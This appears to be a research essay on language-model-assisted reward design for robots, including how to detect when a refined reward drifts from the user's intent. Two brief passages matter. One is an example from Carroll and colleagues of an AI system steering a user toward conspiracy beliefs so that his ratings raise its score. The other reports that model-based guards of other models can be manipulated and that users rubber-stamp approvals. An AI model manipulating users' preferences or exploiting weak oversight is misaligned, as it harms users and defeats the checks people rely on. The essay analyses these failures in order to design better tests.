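Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But six of the nine had asked for suggestions before they wrote a criterion or graded anything, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions matched criteria they already had or whether they adopted criteria that sounded reasonable. One of the two participants who graded first found rules that the prompt did not contain, which suggests that people who start with suggestions could miss some of their own rules.

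A refinement system also influences users by choosing which behaviours they see. Carroll and colleagues show how such influence could raise a system's score. In their example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 points by his original standards, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, influencing him breaks even after two steps and scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step on.

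Standard training of chatbots on human preferences may be even more permissive, according to Carroll and colleagues, because people judge an answer after reading it and their earlier views don't count. Most of the robot systems described so far don't train the language model on the user's reactions, so they have no comparable incentive to persuade. They can still influence the user by accident, and a company that trained its model on approvals from thousands of sessions would create that incentive.

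One reasonable view of a goal that has changed in this way is that the revised version states the user's intent better. People cannot foresee every question that a robot's movement will raise, and a user who has watched the box jerk at low speed knows something they did not know at the start. Knox and colleagues criticise trial-and-error design, but they accept a revision if observing the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of the task and the reward changes only to match that new understanding.

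On the second view, if a system helped shape the goal, the user's final approval doesn't prove that the system was faithful. Approval shows that the specification ended up close to the user's wishes, but not whether it was the specification or the wishes that changed.

These views are compatible, because the first is about what the robot should do next and the second is about what counts as evidence. The robot should normally follow the revised goal, because otherwise it would be overruling the user. But its designers need evidence other than the user's approval to show that refinement served the user well. A record of the user's preferences won't be enough either. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's numbers can also be consistent with an interpretation in which the influence seems welcome.

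### Telling learning from being led

Fixed reference clips can help show whether the user's judgment changed during refinement or only the robot's behavior did. Before the first round, the user rates a few clips, such as a slow and a fast push, or a push with the palms and one with the forearms. After the last round, they rate the same clips again without seeing their earlier answers. Because the clips are the same, a consistent shift in the ratings must come from the user. A second group that rates the clips twice without a refinement session in between would show how much ratings vary anyway.

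A shift could still be learning. To test for this, researchers could give the same task to two groups of users and start them from different versions, one that pushes at 0.2 metres per second and one at 0.6. Both groups would get the same facts about jerking and breakage. The researchers could then calculate

```
carry-over = difference between the groups' final speeds
             / difference between their starting speeds
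```

If the groups finish at 0.35 and 0.45 on average, the carry-over is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A value near 0 means users reached much the same goal wherever the system started, as expected if they were learning facts about the task. A value near 1 means the system's first guess largely determined the result. Users might also stop early because they are tired, so those in both groups should be able to continue as long as they like. Even if the value is low, the system could still have led both groups in the same direction, for instance by never showing a run in which a glass breaks.

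For a single user, the most practical test is to show the first and last versions side by side and ask which they prefer. Since people may favour what they believe they chose, the system should not reveal which version is which until they have answered. It should then ask for a reason, such as "the box jerks when it goes slowly". Designers can check in simulation whether this is true, and ask a new user who knows this fact but did not see the session whether it persuades them too. If the reason is false, or persuades only people who have watched all the intermediate versions, the session probably led the user to their preference.

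All of these tests ask people to judge, and judging may itself shape their preferences. A user who rates a slow push highly before the session may stick to that rating afterwards to seem consistent, like the participant who graded outputs to match earlier grades. Half of the users in such an experiment should skip the first ratings, so that researchers can measure how much the test changes the goal.

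## Tests that reveal drift

A user can approve a version that has drifted, and a robot can keep delivering the box while its reward moves away from what the user wants. A test for drift therefore needs more specific evidence of the user's intent than general approval. The user can rank a few recorded runs to test reward code, or check a plain-language version of a formula. The robot's behaviour is also evidence, and a vision-language model can help look for faults in it.

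### Comparing rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of a set of runs matches a person's. The person compares some recorded runs, and a program adds up the discounted reward that each run would earn under a given version. It then checks every pair that the person compared:

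```
coefficient = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y) )
```

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic that is 1 for full agreement and −1 for opposite rankings. If there are no ties, it equals (P − Q) divided by the total number of pairs.

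Suppose the user has watched four recordings of the package task, each scored from 0 to 1 for progress toward the target, gentle contact and speed. The box holds glassware, so the user would rather it stop short than fly. The first version of the reward weights progress and contact equally. Early policies leave the box short of the target, so the model triples the weight on progress and halves the weight on contact. The user then says the robot is slow, and the model adds a term for speed.

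```
version 1 = progress + contact
version 2 = 3 × progress + 0.5 × contact
version 3 = 3 × progress + 0.5 × contact + speed
```

| Run | Progress | Gentle contact | Speed | User's rank | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful push to the target | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 3.75 |
| B: throw that reaches the target | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.10 | 3.05 | 4.05 |
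| C: careful push that stops short | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| D: robot stands idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Version 1 puts all six pairs in the user's order, so the coefficient is 1. Version 2 scores the throw above the push that stops short, which reverses one pair and lowers the coefficient to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Version 3 also scores the throw above the careful push to the target. This reverses a second pair and lowers the coefficient to (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

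If the robot learns whichever of these behaviours scores highest, it pushes the box carefully in versions 1 and 2 but throws it in version 3. The box reaches the target every time, so the success rate never changes. A user who watches the videos sees nothing wrong until version 3, but the coefficient drops at version 2. The coefficient also takes almost no time to calculate, whereas a humanoid policy takes hours to train.

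The reversed pair in version 2 matters even while the robot behaves well. If the next box is too heavy to push all the way carefully, the robot must either stop short or throw it, and version 2 favours throwing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which an agent has learned which of three states the user likes best but has confused the order of the other two. It behaves perfectly until the best state becomes unreachable, and then it goes to the worst one.

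#### What a drop in the coefficient means

The coefficient gives every pair equal weight. A version whose only change was to rank the push that stops short above the full delivery would also score 0.67, although the robot would immediately stop delivering boxes. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which the reward ranks a one-in-ten risk of a crash above staying parked. Most people would probably prefer to stay parked. If that is the only reversed pair among four options, the coefficient is again 0.67. With more runs, a serious reversal is even easier to overlook. Twelve runs form 66 pairs, so a single reversal lowers the coefficient only to 0.97. A system should therefore show the user the reversed pairs as well as the coefficient.

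Showing the pairs also helps to distinguish drift from a change of mind. The system can ask whether the user would still rather have the box stop short than fly. If they would, the revision has drifted, and if not, the old ranking is out of date. Answering one question about one pair is much less work than ranking everything again.

Some differences between versions rightly have no effect on the coefficient. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping, a bonus that adds reward when the robot gets closer to something and subtracts it when the robot moves away. The proof for shaping requires that the runs in each pair start from the same conditions. In the package task the target moves from run to run, so the user should compare runs that share a target.

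The choice of runs matters more than the formula. If all four recordings showed careful pushes, version 3 could pass the test. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ in kind, and they produced theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. Refinement already produces varied runs, because the early policies fail in many ways. For Booth and colleagues' agent, which looked for food and water on a 4 × 4 grid, coefficients from 12 runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200. A humanoid can go wrong in many more ways than that agent can, so it would probably need a larger set, with new runs added as new faults appear.

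The coefficient also works with an incomplete ranking, so a system may already have the comparisons it needs. In-Context Preference Learning, for example, gets a total of 49 pairwise comparisons from the user's choices, and it could check each later version against the comparisons collected so far without asking the user anything new.

### Whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. After reviewing a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs, participants tried to choose the better of two reward functions for the world of food and water. With only the reward functions, they picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also had the coefficients, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% with a chart of how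 the rankings differed. They also found the task less demanding.

The experiment's design favoured the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues selected rewards that tend to mislead people who judge each situation by its immediate reward, so people may usually choose better than the 65% suggests. The "expert" was a program that ranked runs by how long the agent avoided hunger, and the same measure determined which choice was right. A real user's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce. The experiment still shows that people have trouble working out from a reward's numbers how it ranks runs, even when they know which ranking they want.

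In a second experiment from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. This time the expert was one of the researchers, who had compared pairs of video clips, and participants received 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, everyone could see the total reward for both runs in each pair, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

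This difference is large but comes from very few people. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 0.20. If that figure describes the variation between participants, one of the five must have produced a reward that almost always worked, while the other four produced rewards that almost never did. Different results from a couple of participants could have erased most of the gap. Participants with the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it, so they seem to have searched in a better direction rather than for less time.

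Neither experiment tested whether the coefficient can detect drift while a language model rewrites a reward. The approach would suit ordinary users, though, because they would only have to compare videos and a program would do the rest.

Muslimani and colleagues also developed Soft-TAC, a smooth approximation of the coefficient that lets a computer learn a reward by maximising agreement with a person's choices. Revising rewards to raise the coefficient would weaken it as a test, because a high value would then show only that the system had fitted those particular pairs. To keep an independent check, the system would have to withhold some of the user's comparisons from the model that writes the reward.

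### Distances between rewards

A ranking requires some work from the user. Distances between reward functions require none. Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that other researchers later used to compare generated rewards with hand-written ones. Its first step removes potential-based shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

```
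C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′)
            + average of [ γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′) ]
```

Here s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the next state, while S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping adds a bonus for reaching s′, it also lowers the reward for leaving s′ by a corresponding amount. The formula adds these two changes, so they cancel. The distance then depends only on how strongly the two standardised rewards correlate across a sample of movements.

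Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much a robot can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct:

```
loss ≤ 16 · K · size(R) · distance / (1 − γ)
```

K is at least 1 and grows if the sampled movements poorly represent those of the trained robots. With K at 1 and the discount factor of 0.98 from the package task, a distance of 0.2 limits the loss to 160 times the size of R. But a robot that earned a reward of that size at every step would collect a total of only about 50 times the size of R, so the guarantee is of little use unless the distance is close to zero. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type can guarantee that the loss is small relative to the gap between the best and the worst possible behaviour.

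EPIC also evaluates rewards on movements that cannot happen, because it combines states at random. If the box moves two metres in one fiftieth of a second, code that calculates speed from positions will return 100 metres per second, and a small penalty on speed could dominate the result. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out a similar problem with rewards learned by a neural network, which can be wildly inaccurate on movements unlike those in the training data.

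A greater difficulty in using EPIC to detect drift is that it requires a second reward for comparison, and someone who already had a correct reward would not need to refine one. A system can still measure the distance between successive versions, but this only shows how much the specification has changed, not whether the change was good for the user.

The package example shows that the size of a change can be misleading. Applying EPIC's correlation step to the total rewards of the four runs, a simplification, gives a distance of 0.21 between versions 1 and 2 but only 0.09 between versions 2 and 3. Yet the smaller change is the one that makes the robot throw the box. The totals under versions 2 and 3 correlate at 0.98, mainly because both versions score the idle robot far below the other runs, so the swap between the two best runs barely affects the correlation.

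EPIC is still useful for deciding when to ask the user. A distance of zero between the old and new versions means the revision made no difference that matters, so the user can skip that round. A large distance is a reason to show the user a few runs that the two versions rank differently.

### Reading a formula back

Running reward code is a natural way to test it, because few people can predict its effects by reading it. A temporal logic formula is easier to put into words, so a system can translate it back into plain language (back-translation) and let the user compare the result with what they meant.

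*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an early system, let users correct a formula piece by piece. A language model translated a sentence into a formula and listed which part of the sentence had produced which part of the formula. The user could edit, add or delete these pairs, and the model then used them to write a new formula. For the sentence "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote the equivalent of "a and b always hold". If a user wants a robot to have both hands on a box whenever it touches the box, such a formula would require the robot to touch the box from the first moment, while it is still across the room. The model had translated "b holds as well" as "and b". Changing that to "implies b" led to the correct formula.

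Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a language model. The system translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after up to three rounds of edits. Cosler and colleagues used models from 2022 and appear to have made the edits themselves, knowing which formulas the experts had intended. The result shows that small edits can repair most formulas. It doesn't show that ordinary users would find the right edits, since they would have to understand some logic to see that "and b" is wrong.

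#### A closed loop in plain language

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, removed the formula from the user's view. Their system, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. The user states a requirement in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates it into signal temporal logic.
3. A back-translator describes the formula in plain language.
4. The user accepts the description or says what is wrong with it.
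5. The translator writes a new formula based on the correction and the earlier conversation, for up to ten rounds.

The back-translator receives only the formula because, if it also had the user's requirement, it might simply repeat it and hide a mistake in the translation. People's requests are often vague or incomplete, so translating them into a formula can require guesses. The design relies on the reverse step requiring none, since a formula specifies every threshold, time limit and condition.

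In one session, the requirement was that a projector blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The translator wrote

```
F[0,300] blind_closed
```

This formula is valid and has the right object and the right 300 seconds, but F means "eventually", so the blind could close for one second and open again. In the description, the blind is closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". After the correction, the translator replaced F with G, which means "always". A revision of the package formula could go wrong in the same way if "stay in contact until delivery" became "be in contact at some point before delivery", which would allow the robot to throw the package.

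Ye and Yin tested seven language models on 500 requirements that experts wrote for driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated vehicles. Three language models voted on whether to accept each description, and a simulated user wrote the corrections. In a separate test, people used the system for 40 requirements with each of the seven models.

| Translator | First formula correct | Accepted by the model panel | Corrections per requirement | Accepted by real people |
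|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 | 97.5% |

The improvement seems to have come from the corrections rather than the extra attempts. When the simulated user said only that the formula was wrong, the 7-billion-parameter model produced a correct one in 50% of cases, compared with 76% when it was told what was wrong. But a correction helps only if the translator can act on it. In one session, a small model had to combine four conditions for a robot that delivers food. It repaired the first and left out the other three in all ten rounds, although the description made the omission clear every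 time.

The first two percentage columns measure different things, since a formula can be accepted and still be wrong. Experts confirmed 629 of the 634 panel-accepted formulas they checked, so this difference probably changes the results only slightly. For the sessions with real people, Ye and Yin report how often users accepted a formula but not how often it was right, which would be the most useful number for judging whether people can see drift. In Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment, translating formulas into English did not make people measurably better at judging them. Comparing a description with one's own wishes is probably easier than working out whether a strategy always wins, but Ye and Yin's sessions don't establish how much easier.

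Careless approval can make a system like this much less accurate. When Ye and Yin made the panel accept 10% of wrong formulas, the share of accepted formulas from the 7-billion-parameter translator rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. Each new round gives the panel another chance to accept a wrong formula. Even if a translator never got anything right, the panel would accept one of its formulas within ten rounds in 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The share of correct formulas fell by only about two percentage points for the strongest models, which rarely produced wrong ones.

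#### What a faithful description leaves out

If a formula has no speed limit, its description does not mention speed, so the user has to notice the omission. Ye and Yin's test set included 43 incomplete requirements, but the simulated user had the complete text and always knew what to add. A person who has not thought about how fast the glassware should move has no complete text to consult. Highlighting any condition that was in the previous description but not in the new one would help the user notice drift, but it would not reveal a condition that was never there.

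The words in a description also have to match what the robot measures. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that existing systems translate the logic of a sentence reliably but struggle to link its terms to conditions in a particular environment. For example, "the robot touches the box" may accurately describe the symbol "touching" even if the software behind that symbol counts hands that hover a centimetre away.

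Back-translation is less suited to reward code. It could accurately describe version 2 as counting progress six times as much as gentle contact, and a user could easily approve that description without realising that a throw now scores higher than a careful push that stops short. The reversed pair of videos is much clearer for rewards.

### Inspecting what the robot does

Rankings and descriptions test the specification, but the robot's behaviour is what affects the user. A vision-language model can check far more runs than a person would, and it may detect faults that nobody thought to rule out. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, tested this on 175 videos of household tasks, most of which they recorded with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. Many of the videos showed a task completed in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors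 with the points first.

GPT-4V found 69% of the main faults that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Both figures come from videos that contained a fault, so they exclude false alarms about good runs. Most of the model's errors were criticisms of events that had not happened, and it seldom objected to something harmless. It therefore judged fairly accurately what people dislike but often misidentified what happened in the video. When Guan and colleagues told the model which of the events it mentioned had occurred, the share of valid criticisms rose above 98%, and it still found almost as many faults.

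In a simulator, a program could supply much of this information. If the model reports that the box hit the wall, the program can check the recorded positions. That would filter out false alarms, but it wouldn't catch faults the model had missed. GPT-4V is an old model, and newer ones probably see better. But in the recent comparison of reward-writing systems, Claude Opus 5 still rated strong policies much less accurately than people did.

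Some faults leave too little trace in a video for any model to find. For instance, a robot can strain a cabinet hinge without visible damage. Guan and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of videos when the fault is subtle, because it is easier to tell which of two robots opened a door more forcefully than to judge one alone. For the package, an even better test is to record the peak force on the box and the share of the push during which both hands touch it, and to report both for every version. These measurements cover only the conditions somebody thought to measure. A model that watches the video can sometimes detect violations of other conditions if those conditions are common knowledge. It might flag a robot for dragging a box over a rug, but it can't detect that this particular box holds glasses.

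Bad behaviour can come from a specification that has drifted or from a learner that has failed to optimise a good reward. The ranking test can help to tell which. If the robot has started to throw the box but the latest reward still ranks the user's recorded runs correctly, training is a likely cause, although those runs may not include the fault. If the coefficient has fallen but the robot behaves as before, the specification has probably drifted.

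### The objection that model checks are circular

Several of these tests use one model to check another's interpretation of the user's request. Suppose the user asks for the package to be moved "over to the door," meaning beside it, but the first model interprets the phrase as right in front of it. A second model with similar training may interpret it the same way and approve the result, in which case its approval provides no new evidence about what the user meant.

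In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make a similar argument about software agents. They call it a "circular dependency" when one language model guards another, because an attacker who can manipulate the first may be able to manipulate the second. They also note that such a guard compares the agent's actions with the user's request, which is often too imprecise for that comparison. None of the 21 commercial systems they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's request, while 15 asked the user to approve individual actions. Market practice is weak evidence about reliability, however, since Wang and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid automatic checks partly because users can't see them working.

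A household robot usually faces no attacker, so the concern is mainly that the models share misreadings. Back-translation avoids much of this problem when a person makes the final comparison, because the back-translator only has to describe a formula, not guess what the user wants. Wang and colleagues accept that a model may be suitable for judging such narrow, structured material. Shared misreadings are a greater concern in Ye and Yin's main experiment, where models also decided whether the description matched the requirement. The expert audit provides independent evidence there, and it found few errors. But the experts could only check the formulas against the recorded intent, so the audit can't rule out errors about wishes that nobody wrote down.

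This problem applies most strongly to video judging, because the model has to decide what to look for as well as what it sees. Using a different model, or one that has not seen the earlier rounds, should help. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation gave grades much closer to the human ones. But separate copies can still misread "over to the door" in the same way.

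Other checks don't rely on a model's judgment. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is computed by simple arithmetic from a person's choices. For formulas, English and colleagues supply each requirement in their test set with one sequence of events that satisfies it and one that violates it, and a program can check whether a translation classifies both correctly. For the projector blind, a useful violating sequence would have it close for a minute and then open. The faulty formula accepts this sequence, so the program would catch the error. But whoever writes the sequences has to know the right answer. If the same model writes both the formula and the examples, the check depends on the model's judgment again.

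A system could leave that judgement to the user. When the translator produces one formula for "at some point" and another for "throughout", a program can search for a sequence that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and show it as a short animation. The user only has to say whether it would be acceptable for the blind to open after a minute. They don't need to know logic for this, and no model has to interpret their original sentence. But the search can only find differences between formulas the system has already written, so if every candidate puts the package in front of the door, no animation will show it beside the door.

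Wang and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on people. They describe users who face dozens of approval requests as "OK-button machines", and cite evidence that people clicked through more than 90% of browser security warnings without reading them. Back-translation would be useless if the user approved every description, even if the descriptions were accurate. It therefore makes sense to run automatic checks after every revision and involve the user only when two runs have swapped order or a condition has disappeared.

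## Correcting a goal without losing earlier feedback

When a test reveals that a revised reward ranks two runs in the wrong order, the language model has to repair the reward, and the repair can break something that used to work. In the usual cycle, the model starts from the latest version as if it were the goal, so anything an earlier revision lost stays lost until the user asks for it again. The alternative is to treat each version as evidence about the goal. A version shows what somebody thought would work in the situations they had in mind, and later versions add to this evidence without cancelling it.

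### A reward as evidence of what its designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

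Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is likely to write a given reward if it produces good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment they had in mind. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a spread of possible true rewards:

```
P(written reward | w)  ∝  exp(β · w·φ)
P(w | written reward)  ∝  exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w) × P(w)
```

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and φ describes the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, for example as counts of steps and grass squares. If w is correct, w·φ is the true score of that behaviour. β is higher for more reliable designers, and P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

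Suppose every step costs 1 point and Alice could have written only two rewards. One leads the robot along a dirt path of eight steps, and the other along a direct route of five steps, three of them on grass. She writes the first. If each grass square costs her 3 extra points, the dirt path scores −8 and the direct route −14, and with β at 1 she would choose the dirt-path reward 99.8% of the time. If grass costs nothing extra, the scores are −8 and −5, and she would choose it only 4.7% of the time. If both possibilities were equally likely at first, her choice raises the probability that she dislikes grass from 50% to 95%.

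It has learned nothing about lava. Neither route contains any, so every weight on lava leads to the same scores and stays exactly as plausible as before. Suppose a lava square could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, all equally plausible, and the robot must now choose between four steps that cross two lava squares and seven steps on dirt. On average, lava is worth 0, so a robot that plans with the average takes the short route, at −4 instead of −7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible case instead:

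```
chosen route = the route with the highest value of  min over w of (w·φ)
```

The short route could score as low as −24, so the robot stays on the dirt. It would have made the same choice if the unknown squares had been gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

In simulated grids, the robot reliably avoided lava with this method when it had a separate measurement for each type of terrain. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only grass, dirt and targets. The inference was harder in that case because it involved both finding a reward that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and estimating how uncertain that reward was. The researchers supplied the written rewards, so these experiments don't show how well the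 assumption describes people. The method also can't make a robot cautious about something its software doesn't record. If the humanoid's software records positions but not forces, the reward has no weight on impact for the method to treat as uncertain.

### When the user only accepted the code

Alice writes her own reward and knows roughly what it will make the robot do. But in a refinement session, the language model writes the code, and the user watches a video and accepts the result, so the code and the acceptance are separate pieces of evidence.

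The code shows how the model interpreted the instruction. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walker and chose the right three quantities: forward speed, upright posture and torso height. But it also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither is a mistake in the task. The choice of quantities was good evidence of what the task required, but the numbers were mostly the model's guesses. A user who accepted this code after watching a slow walk would not have endorsed either limit.

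The meaning of the acceptance depends on what else the user could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets all feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assumes people are more likely to choose options that lead to behaviour they value. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen this over letting it continue. Similarly, a user who accepts a version has chosen it over another round. This shows that they found the behaviour in the video at least as good as what they expected from another round, after taking the hours of waiting into account.

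This can be very weak evidence. Suppose the humanoid pushes the box with its palms, and the user is equally likely to want palms or not to care. A user who wants palms would write a reward for palms, or accept one, 95% of the time. One who doesn't care might write such a reward half the time but accept it 90% of the time. The probability that the user wants palms is then

```
if the user wrote the reward:      0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) = 66%
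if the user only accepted it:      0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%
```

If a system treats a user's acceptance of code as if the user had written it, the system assumes that the user considered and rejected alternatives they never saw. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated this kind of error in small grids with lava. The errors usually did no harm, with a median loss of zero for every type they tested. When the robot's list of the person's options contained all the real ones plus a better one that the person hadn't considered, the average loss was 0.23 points. When the list included the better option but lacked some of the real ones, the average loss rose to 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7.

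In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person preferred. One simulated person had only two bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it concluded that the person liked long routes and lava. Similarly, if a user picked the gentler of two throws, a system that wrongly counted a careful push among the options would conclude that the user likes throws. The system can avoid this mistake by storing the options it showed with each answer.

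A user's choice from a small, known set of rewards can also reveal more than their approval of a single reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the user repeatedly chooses from a few candidate rewards by comparing the behaviour each produces. The system picks the candidates whose comparison should be most informative. This would suit a language model that drafts several rewards per round. In one example, Alice's booking assistant finds her a good flight, but its reward has no penalty for overnight flights because none had ever been the assistant's top choice. Asking her to compare two second-best flights, one of them overnight, reveals that the penalty is missing. In simulations, as few as five questions, even with randomly chosen small sets, led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design. The users were also simulated,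 and the method can't determine the weight of anything absent from the training environment.

### One reward for each situation

A designer who revises one reward to suit every situation often fixes one and breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and combined the rewards afterwards. This method, independent reward design, multiplies the evidence:

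```
P(w | all rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(reward 1 | w, environment 1)
                          × P(reward 2 | w, environment 2) × …
```

For the package task, the user might choose one reward for a room with a rug and another for a narrow doorway. Correcting the doorway reward would then leave the evidence from the room with the rug intact.

Ratner and colleagues tested independent design with 30 people on a grid task and 60 people who set rewards for a robot arm near a vase and a person. On average, participants took 51% less time than when they had to find one reward for all environments, and the robot lost 70% less reward in new environments. With five relevant features, independent design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them, and did about as well as the usual method when each contained only two or all five. Participants saw the desired path and only had to reproduce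 it, so the experiments show that people can express a known goal this way, but not that the method helps them discover what they want.

The multiplication assumes that each reward is independent evidence, which is usually false for successive versions from a language model. In one ICPL search, the model invented a target speed in the first round and copied it into the next four. If the first version made one reading of the user's intent twice as likely, counting all five versions separately would make it 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. A system should therefore count each user response once and give no extra weight to code the model has carried over.

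### Looking for situations where the reward might fail

Saved evidence covers only situations that have already come up. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that proposes new ones. The system keeps a distribution over possible true rewards and estimates how much the designer's response to each candidate environment would narrow it. The most informative environments tend to be those where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. The designer watches what the robot does in the proposed environment and revises the reward. In one mode, the revised reward must also work in all earlier environments, which protects the progress made in earlier rounds.

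Fourteen robotics experts tried this with a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. In new traffic, the car broke fewer of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions, when its reward was designed using scenes the system proposed rather than random or especially crowded ones. Some of the proposed scenes also revealed problems that the rules missed, including several near-crashes that the experts rated as bad driving. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution. Each design session had only four rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts through a long refinement.

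The method requires computing the robot's best behaviour under many possible rewards, which is feasible for a car that can plan its route quickly. For the humanoid, training each policy takes six hours on a graphics processor, so training one for each of 100 candidate rewards would take at least 600 hours. Scoring existing recordings under each candidate, then showing the user two runs that the candidates rank differently, would take less computation but miss behaviour that no recording contains.

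### Changing only what the user mentioned

A correction can also do less damage if it changes less. Earlier, a user pushed a robot arm down because it carried a cup too high, and the same push happened to move the cup closer to a laptop. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), *QuickLAP*, the user can explain such a push in words. One language model marks which features the remark concerns. Another estimates how their weights should change and how clearly the remark implies this. The system combines these estimates with the evidence from the push, and limits how readily each weight can move:

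```
allowed variance = α × (mentioned + ε)      mentioned = 1 or 0
```

If ε is 0.01 and the user says "keep it lower", the push changes the weight on distance from the laptop only about 1% as much as if the user had mentioned the laptop. In simulated driving and manipulation, Abi Nader and colleagues reduced the error in the learned rewards by more than 70% compared with methods that used only the push or combined the push with language using simpler rules. Participants in two user studies also found the system easier to understand.

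Keeping a reward term's weight fixed doesn't always preserve its effect, though. If the user says the box stops short and the model triples the weight on progress, gentle contact counts for much less, even at the same weight. The system therefore also has to check which behaviours score highest under the new reward.

### Keeping every weighting that fits

Shi and Knox (August 2026) propose a stricter way to preserve earlier preferences in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They first derive measurable quantities from the user's objectives, then look for weights that agree with every comparison the user has made. If the reward is a weighted sum of these quantities, each comparison rules out all weightings on one side of a straight boundary, and the weightings that remain form the feasible region.

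The package task, for example, has two weights, p for progress and c for gentle contact, where p + c = 1. Before any feedback, c can be anything from 0 to 1. The user first prefers a careful push that stops short (progress 0.6, contact 0.9) over a throw that reaches the target (1.0, 0.1). They then prefer a slightly rough delivery (1.0, 0.6) over a very gentle push that barely moves the box (0.2, 1.0).

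```
first:   0.6p + 0.9c > 1.0p + 0.1c   →   c > p/2   →   c > 1/3
second:  1.0p + 0.6c > 0.2p + 1.0c   →   c < 2p    →   c < 2/3
```

Any c between 1/3 and 2/3 fits both preferences. The earlier revision, which gave progress a weight of 3 and contact a weight of 0.5, has a c of 0.14, so the system could reject it without training a policy.

Now suppose the user prefers a rough delivery (1.0, 0.3) to a careful push that ends just short of the target (0.8, 0.9). This requires c to be below 1/4, which contradicts the first preference. The feasible region is therefore empty, since no choice of these two weights can satisfy both preferences.

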